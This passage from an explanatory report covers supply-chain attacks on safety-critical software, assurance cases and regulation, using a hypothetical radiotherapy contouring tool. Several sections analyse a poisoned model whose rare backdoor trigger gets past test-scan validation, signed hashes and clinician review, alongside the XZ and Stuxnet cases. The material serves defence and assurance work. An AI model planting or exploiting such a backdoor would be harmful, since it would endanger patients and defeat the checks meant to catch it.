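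The hospital could compare the two vendors' SBOMs to find what their products share, but those lists are often incomplete. They may omit the most important things, such as a public model that both vendors adapted, a collection of scans that both trained on, or a compiler that both used. A compiler altered in the way Thompson described could put the same hidden code into both programs.

A second program also adds dependencies that attackers could compromise. The two programs together have 2,700 different dependencies, so the chance that at least one dependency is compromised rises from 1.5% to 2.7% a year. An attacker who controls either program can make the outlines disagree and delay treatment. A delay is usually better than an unnoticed wrong dose, but it can harm a patient with a fast-growing tumour.

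### Reading a value back

After sending a value to a controller, a program can read it back and compare the two. This check would probably have exposed Sharp7Extend, which dropped about 80% of writes while reporting success. Nothing in Pandya's account suggests that the package falsified reads, so reading back after a lost write should have returned the old value, and the program could have raised an alarm the first time this happened.

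A more careful attacker could have made the package remember each value and return it on request. Stuxnet used a related method. According to Mohan and colleagues, it monitored the data passing between a computer and a Siemens controller, replaced parts of the controller's program and hid the changes from engineers. In one instance, it set the frequency of a motor, normally 807 to 1,210 hertz, to 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, while operators saw nothing wrong.

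A better check bypasses the suspect library, for example by using a position switch on the valve, wired to a separate controller. Even this can't show that the program asked for the right position. A single check also misses later changes. The attackers at the French blood service raised the temperature thresholds on equipment that was already running, so only repeated checks would have caught the change.

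### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a product is fit for a stated use. It divides a main claim about the product into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so that an outsider can judge whether the conclusion follows. When the main claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*, new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval.

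Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, examined how such an argument changes when somebody may be attacking the product. They began with an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body. The hazards stayed the same, but the engineers' judgements about their likelihood might not. Several parts of the argument needed more support:

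- The supply chain has to deliver a device equivalent to the one that somebody evaluated.
- Development tools must not insert malicious code or deliberately leave problems out of their reports.
- The device has to stay safe as attackers improve and its defences weaken, which may shorten its working life.
- Protective barriers have to remain independent when an attacker is trying to defeat several at once.

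The claim that delivered devices are equivalent to the evaluated device would fail if an attacker replaced a package after the evaluation. But if the evaluated device already contained the XZ backdoor, every delivered device would contain it too, and the claim would still hold. The engineers would then need evidence that the evaluated device had no planted code, which is much harder to get.

Later work has applied the idea more widely. Another paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, called *Security-Informed Safety*, brings security into the safety demonstration of a smart device. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) says engineers had lacked a framework for arguing about safety and security together, and offers one. Practice may be simpler. In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020), an interviewee described checking suppliers' security by testing a sample of the requirements.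 For safety-critical functions such as braking, the company sometimes also asked suppliers for a safety case.

### An argument for the contouring tool

*Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024) presents an assurance case for software that outlines the aorta in three-dimensional scans. The contouring company could write a similar one, and its top claim might be that a wrong outline from the tool will never cause a patient to receive a harmful dose.

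| Sub-claim | Evidence | How a poisoned model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool outlines organs accurately | tests of the compiled model on 2,000 scans that clinicians have outlined | no test scan contains the trigger |
| Hospitals run the version that the company tested | signed hashes, build records and secure updates | the model was poisoned before the company downloaded it, so every hash matches |
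| Somebody catches a wrong outline before treatment | clinician review and an independent dose check | the error is small enough to look normal, and the dose check uses the same outline |

The trigger defeats the first sub-claim without making any of its evidence false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest a way to expose this weakness. They ask how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

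(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)).

The maximum score is 1, and evidence that scores near 0 is almost worthless. Suppose an accurate model has a 95% chance of passing the company's tests and an inaccurate one has a 5% chance. As evidence of ordinary accuracy, a pass scores 0.9. In the earlier example, the backdoor's trigger is so rare that the 2,000 scans have only a 0.2% chance of including it. An accurate model with that backdoor would still have about a 94.8% chance of passing, so as evidence that there is no backdoor, the same pass scores about 0.001. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but numbers make the difference between these two claims easier to see.

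The top claim now depends almost entirely on the third sub-claim. A clinician who knows the anatomy and looks at the scan is a real barrier, because altering the model doesn't change what the clinician knows. An independent dose check recalculates the dose with separate software, which can expose a fault in the planning system. But if the check takes the spinal cord's position from the contouring tool, it will correctly calculate a safe dose for the wrong location. To catch that error, the check would need a second outline of the cord from a clinician or an unrelated model.

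Suppose a clinician catches 90% of outlines that are a centimetre out, and a separate check that draws its own outline catches 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss 2% of the errors. But a backdoored model works well until the trigger appears. After several hundred good outlines, the clinician may trust the model too readily and start to skim, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias". If the clinician then catches only half of the bad outlines, both checks miss 10%. The share could be even higher, because a small, plausible error is hard for both checks to catch.

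The hospital could measure this by occasionally showing clinicians deliberately wrong outlines and counting how many they correct, with safeguards to keep those outlines out of treatment. The results would be much better evidence for the third sub-claim than a written policy that clinicians review every outline.

### When to install an update

Security engineers want to fix an announced flaw quickly because attackers can read the announcement too, but safety engineers want to verify the changed product again before anyone relies on it. Every update could also introduce planted code.

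Suppose researchers disclose four serious flaws a year in the contouring tool's dependencies, and the company takes three months to test each fix and install it everywhere. On average, the tool will have one publicly known serious flaw at any time (4 × ¼). If the company takes one month, the average falls to a third.

Re-verifying the contouring tool would mean rerunning the 2,000 test scans, comparing the new outlines with the old ones and reconsidering any hazard the change could affect. Much of this can be automated. But a harmless update can change how a calculation is rounded and move some outlines slightly. If 40 outlines changed and a clinician spent 15 minutes checking each, that review alone would take 10 hours. The company would also have to decide how much change to allow, and a small malicious change could fall within that limit.

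Like the cooldowns some developers set on new packages, a delay also gives other people time to expose a malicious release before it reaches hospitals.

In 2012, Mohan and colleagues could assume that safety-critical systems were rarely updated, and only by trusted engineers working on site. That is no longer true of many cars, and even a trusted engineer can unknowingly install a poisoned library. Their architecture still eases the conflict between patching quickly and verifying safety. If safety depends on a small, separate monitor, the company can replace the complex controller without verifying the monitor again, as long as the change doesn't affect the monitor's assumptions. A company can also block a vulnerable feature immediately and take longer over the permanent repair.

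### Hospital devices that nobody can patch

Some hospital devices never get a repair, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or the old hardware can't run the new software. The hospital then has to protect the device through the network around it. For the hypothetical workstation with the XZ backdoor, it could block remote logins except through one monitored gateway, allow connections only to the scanner and the planning system, and watch for any other traffic. These measures would make the backdoor hard to reach, but they wouldn't stop code set to activate on a certain date, such as the code in the database packages published alongside Sharp7Extend.

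Dividing a network into small sections in this way is called microsegmentation. In Help Net Security's *Yes, but securely* (2026), Rocco Saviano of the Istituto Nazionale Tumori, an Italian cancer hospital and research institute, explains that it lets staff isolate a compromised part while the rest of the hospital keeps working. If a nurse can't open a patient's chemotherapy plan, staff use an authorised alternative source and carry out clinical checks before treatment continues, rather than giving the drugs from memory.

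Many hospitals separate their networks less well than this. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports that the security company Claroty found 14,624 game consoles in hospitals, mostly for young patients. About 95% were on the same networks as equipment used in patient care, where an attacker could use a compromised console to look for medical devices. An assurance case that relies on segmentation should therefore include a recent network scan, because the actual network may differ from the one in the design diagram.

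Protective measures also have to suit the people who use the device. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium points out that ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift because delays may affect care. He adds that people work around controls that get in their way. For example, if a gateway took five minutes to open, staff might soon be given a permanent exception.

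### Confirmation bias

People who argue that their product is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. For example, a British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

In *NYTimes*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She preferred detailed rules based on past accidents. She also doubted that governments could hire enough experts to judge a different argument for every product, noting that the United States had about 60 offshore inspectors for 3,500 installations. She added that civil aviation, which uses prescriptive rules, has one of the best safety records.

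That last point is weaker than it looks. Leveson wrote in the same thread that it is "dicey at best" to credit accident rates in different countries to their ways of regulating, and industries differ at least as much. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, replied that someone still has to decide whether a rule suits a particular product, and a safety case records that decision. But he wasn't convinced that any industry consistently used safety cases properly. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another mailing-list reply, reports no systematic bias among the assessors its writer knew. This is an experienced person's impression, and bias is hard to see from inside a profession. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, consider the risk of bias credible and the evidence for safety cases' value poor, but note that most other safety activities lack such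 evidence too.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the danger and try to build doubt into the method. They ask engineers to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and to record how they dealt with each one. Engineers can also write a countercase, an argument that the product is unsafe. *CoDefeater* (2024) tries using language models to suggest defeaters that engineers have missed.

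The search for defeaters can become a formality. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, report that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit. They propose a standard card that records who raised a doubt, why it matters, how the engineers answered it and what risk remains. They have shown that the card works in two case studies but have not tested whether it helps engineers find more problems.

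Leveson's objection is a good reason not to treat a finished assurance case as proof of safety. But prescriptive rules don't solve the problem of planted code, because existing safety standards were written mainly to catch mistakes. A countercase at least makes somebody look for the gap an attacker would use. At the contouring company, one engineer could argue that the downloaded model is poisoned and that clinicians will miss the error. The test results and signatures would be weak evidence against that argument, and the company would have no good answer if nobody had measured how often clinicians catch wrong outlines.

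## What do regulators require of manufacturers and open-source projects?

Regulators put nearly all the legal responsibility for third-party software on the company that sells the finished product, and very little on the people who wrote the components. Medical devices, cars and aircraft have their own rules, and a new European law covers most other connected products, including industrial controllers. Together these laws make manufacturers track their components, fix known flaws and report attacks, but they do less to expose undiscovered planted malicious code.

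### Medical devices in the United States

Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port is enough, because someone could use it to connect the device even if the manufacturer didn't intend that. The contouring tool runs on a networked hospital computer, so it would almost certainly qualify.

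A manufacturer that asks the FDA for permission to sell a cyber device has to provide:

- a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale;
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as its update servers, are secure;
- an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The manufacturer must also release patches. It can patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle if it can justify the cycle's length, but it must patch as soon as possible any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

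These duties are legally binding, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet them is not. The agency recommends that the SBOM include the components' own dependencies. It also asks manufacturers to state whether anyone still maintains each component and when support ends. For many of the contouring tool's 1,500 dependencies, the manufacturer could say only that a volunteer maintains the component and has promised no support.

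The FDA accepts that nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so it asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit each weakness. This approach is little help with a backdoor the manufacturer hasn't found.

One part of the FDA's guidance fits machine learning poorly. The agency asks for less security documentation when a modified device needs a new submission but the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's architecture, structure or connections. The contouring company could argue that replacing its model's weights with newly downloaded ones is such a change, even though a poisoned model's backdoor is in its weights.

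RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* reports that the February 2026 revision aligned the guidance with new quality-management rules. The duties concerning third-party software changed little. Section 524B applies when a manufacturer makes a submission, so an older device can stay in use without meeting the section's requirements until a change to the device requires a new submission.

### Cars and aircraft

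UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply to new cars in the European Union, Japan and several other markets. The United States doesn't use them, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity before an authority will approve a new type of vehicle. The carmaker has to show how it manages risks from suppliers, watch for attacks on cars already on the road, and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes software that somebody manipulated before the update process began, even though the process itself was intact. A poisoned library inside a correctly signed update fits that description. But the protection the regulation lists for this threat is a secure update procedure, which would not help if the carmaker itself had signed the poisoned software.

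UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates. The carmaker must protect updates from tampering, assess whether each one affects safety or anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, and record which software versions belong to which vehicles. If someone discovered years later that a version was malicious, those records would help the carmaker find the affected cars.

Aviation regulators oversee organisations as well as aircraft. The EU's Part-IS rules have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. These organisations must manage any information-security risk that could affect flight safety, including risks they share with suppliers, and report serious incidents. The rules would cover a designer's build server if tampering with it could endanger an aircraft.

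The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has concentrated on the aircraft, and for years has attached cybersecurity conditions to individual designs. These conditions require the manufacturer to show that unauthorised electronic access can't make the aircraft unsafe. In August 2024 the FAA proposed turning them into general rules for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

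The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin, manufacturers may not release products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also fix new ones for as long as they expect customers to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter.

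Manufacturers also have to draw up an SBOM, but it only has to cover "top-level" dependencies, the ones a product uses directly. This is a serious weakness. If a product contained LiteLLM only because MLflow needed it, a minimal SBOM would list MLflow but not LiteLLM.

Manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" over outside components, including free ones. Depending on the risk, they should do one or more of the following:

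1. Check whether the component carries the CE mark, which shows that its manufacturer claims to meet the Act.
2. Check whether it receives regular security updates.
3. Look for it in public vulnerability databases.
4. Carry out additional security tests.

These checks are reasonable for neglected components with old flaws, but they would probably not have exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils.

The Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the maintainer and repair its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must also share the code. Before the Act, a company could keep its fix private, even if other users of the component remained vulnerable.

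A product sold before 11 December 2027 is exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies it. An industrial controller bought in mid-2027 could therefore run for fifteen years without being subject to those duties.

### What the exclusions leave out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, vehicles and aviation products that are already covered by their own EU rules. But it counts a component sold separately as a product, so its supplier may have duties under the Act even when the manufacturer that buys the component doesn't.

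| Product | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The contouring tool, sold as a medical device | no |
| An electronic system delivered inside an approved car | no |
| The same system sold separately, outside vehicle approval | yes |
| A certified aircraft product | no |
| A PLC for a chemical plant | yes |
| A general-purpose Linux distribution sold commercially to a device maker | yes, to the seller |
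| A library that a volunteer gives away | no |

Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* distinguishes between the two car systems and calls the exclusions "carefully drawn boundaries".

If the contouring company buys its Linux distribution, the seller will have to provide security updates and report attacks. The company's own duties come from European medical-device law, which requires risk management and IT security measures. It has no due-diligence duty under the Act. Most of its Python packages come from people who give them away, and neither law makes them responsible for what they publish.

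### Volunteers and stewards

The European Union's lawmakers wanted to regulate the sale of software without driving away people who share it. Publishing open-source code without making money from it doesn't count as a commercial activity, and neither does releasing new versions regularly or accepting donations without intending to profit. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project has no duties. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, would therefore not have been its "manufacturer", even though companies built it into their products.

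The Act creates a third category between volunteers and manufacturers, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the Act, but they can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

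A registry doesn't become a seller merely by hosting packages. But hosting can count as support for a project, so the organisation behind a registry might be a steward.

The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects it to influence national authorities (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*). Open Source For You reports that it confirms the general exemption for freely available software outside commercial activity (*EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*).

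### A warning within 24 hours

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

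A vulnerability triggers this duty only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, and nobody has found such evidence for the backdoor in XZ Utils. But the duty also covers severe incidents, including any that has led, or could lead, to malicious code in a product. A manufacturer that discovered it had shipped the XZ backdoor would probably have to report it as a severe incident. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates. It adds that the reporting period starts once the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment.

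The reports go to national response teams and ENISA through one online platform. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies have to fill in a web form, because the first version can't accept reports from their software. If a poisoned library reached 500 manufacturers, the authorities might receive 500 early warnings about the same code. Filing them would be tedious for the companies, but the warnings would show the authorities where the library had spread. Stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027.

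### Poisoned data and models

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or "pre-trained components". These components include downloaded models that companies adapt for their own use, and tampering with such a model is the attack that most threatens the contouring tool.

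In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The later date would probably apply to the contouring tool. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

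The manufacturer of a product that falls under both laws can use its Cyber Resilience Act paperwork to show that the product meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The contouring company can't, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

The words "where appropriate" don't specify how much checking of a downloaded model is enough. Testing can't rule out a backdoor, so an assessor will have to decide.

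### Washington drops a requirement

The US government also influences software through what it buys. Under the Biden administration, companies selling software to federal agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices. The Trump administration withdrew that policy in January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set requirements based on its own risks. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, but they can choose whether to use the old form and whether to require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) adds that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules.

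Some of the companies that had to sign the form disagreed with Vought. Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, for the industry group SAFECode, that the form was not especially burdensome and that its main fault was covering only some of the practices in the government's own framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), expects the new approach to create uncertainty for suppliers.

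Vought is right that a signed form proves little, and even one filled in honestly would not have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM. But if every agency writes its own questionnaire, suppliers may face more paperwork. The memo doesn't affect section 524B, so medical-device makers must still give the FDA an SBOM.

### Have the rules made products safer?

There is little evidence on whether these requirements work, and little of it concerns planted code. The European law is too new to judge. In the United States, the FDA can refuse a submission that lacks the required information, and MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* (2026) adds that violating section 524B's requirements is a prohibited act. But a refusal over a missing software bill of materials (SBOM) would show only that the FDA enforces the rule.

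Regulators could act on insecure devices before section 524B existed. In 2017 Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to fix an accidental security vulnerability. Patients kept their pacemakers, and the recall let clinics install an update.

Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) links the FDA's requirements to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover money from suppliers that deceive it. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security vulnerabilities. The Justice Department alleged that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The settlement gives manufacturers a financial reason to describe their security accurately, though it isn't a finding of guilt.

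There is also little public evidence about the quality of SBOMs in regulated products. GitHub's automatic SBOMs leave out suppliers, so a device maker that submitted one unchanged would fall short of the FDA's recommendations. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers record what share of vulnerabilities they patch and how long each patch takes to reach devices in use. If the agency published those figures in aggregate, outsiders could see whether patching was getting faster.

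### Who should pay?

Volunteers object to being treated as suppliers. In January 2022 a large company sent Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a list of questions about Log4j and asked for answers within 24 hours. He had not written Log4j, and the company had never paid him. He offered to answer once the company bought a support contract.

A new European product-liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective software even if they were not at fault. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a poisoned open-source package in a medical device injured a patient, the patient could claim against the device maker but not against the volunteer who maintains the package. That seems fair, since the device maker chose the package and earned money from it.

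Manufacturers, too, can reasonably complain that they are responsible for code whose authors owe them nothing, and that a small company can't investigate 1,500 projects. The Cyber Resilience Act may also create more work for the volunteers it exempts. If a hundred manufacturers find the same flaw in a library, each must report it to the maintainer, who may have only an evening a week to read the reports.

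Separate checks are also wasteful. If 2,000 manufacturers each spent four hours examining XZ Utils, the total would be 8,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, and four hours would probably not be enough to find a hidden backdoor. The money spent on this work could instead pay an experienced second maintainer for several years.

Public funders similarly argue for treating open-source software as shared infrastructure. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for work on projects including curl and Log4j. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security assessments of open-source projects. Manufacturers or public bodies could pay for these assessments, and a single good one could serve every company that uses the component.

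Pooled funding is the better use of money, but someone still has to decide whom to pay. In 2023, a fund looking to support a hard-working XZ Utils contributor might well have chosen Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in the software the following year.
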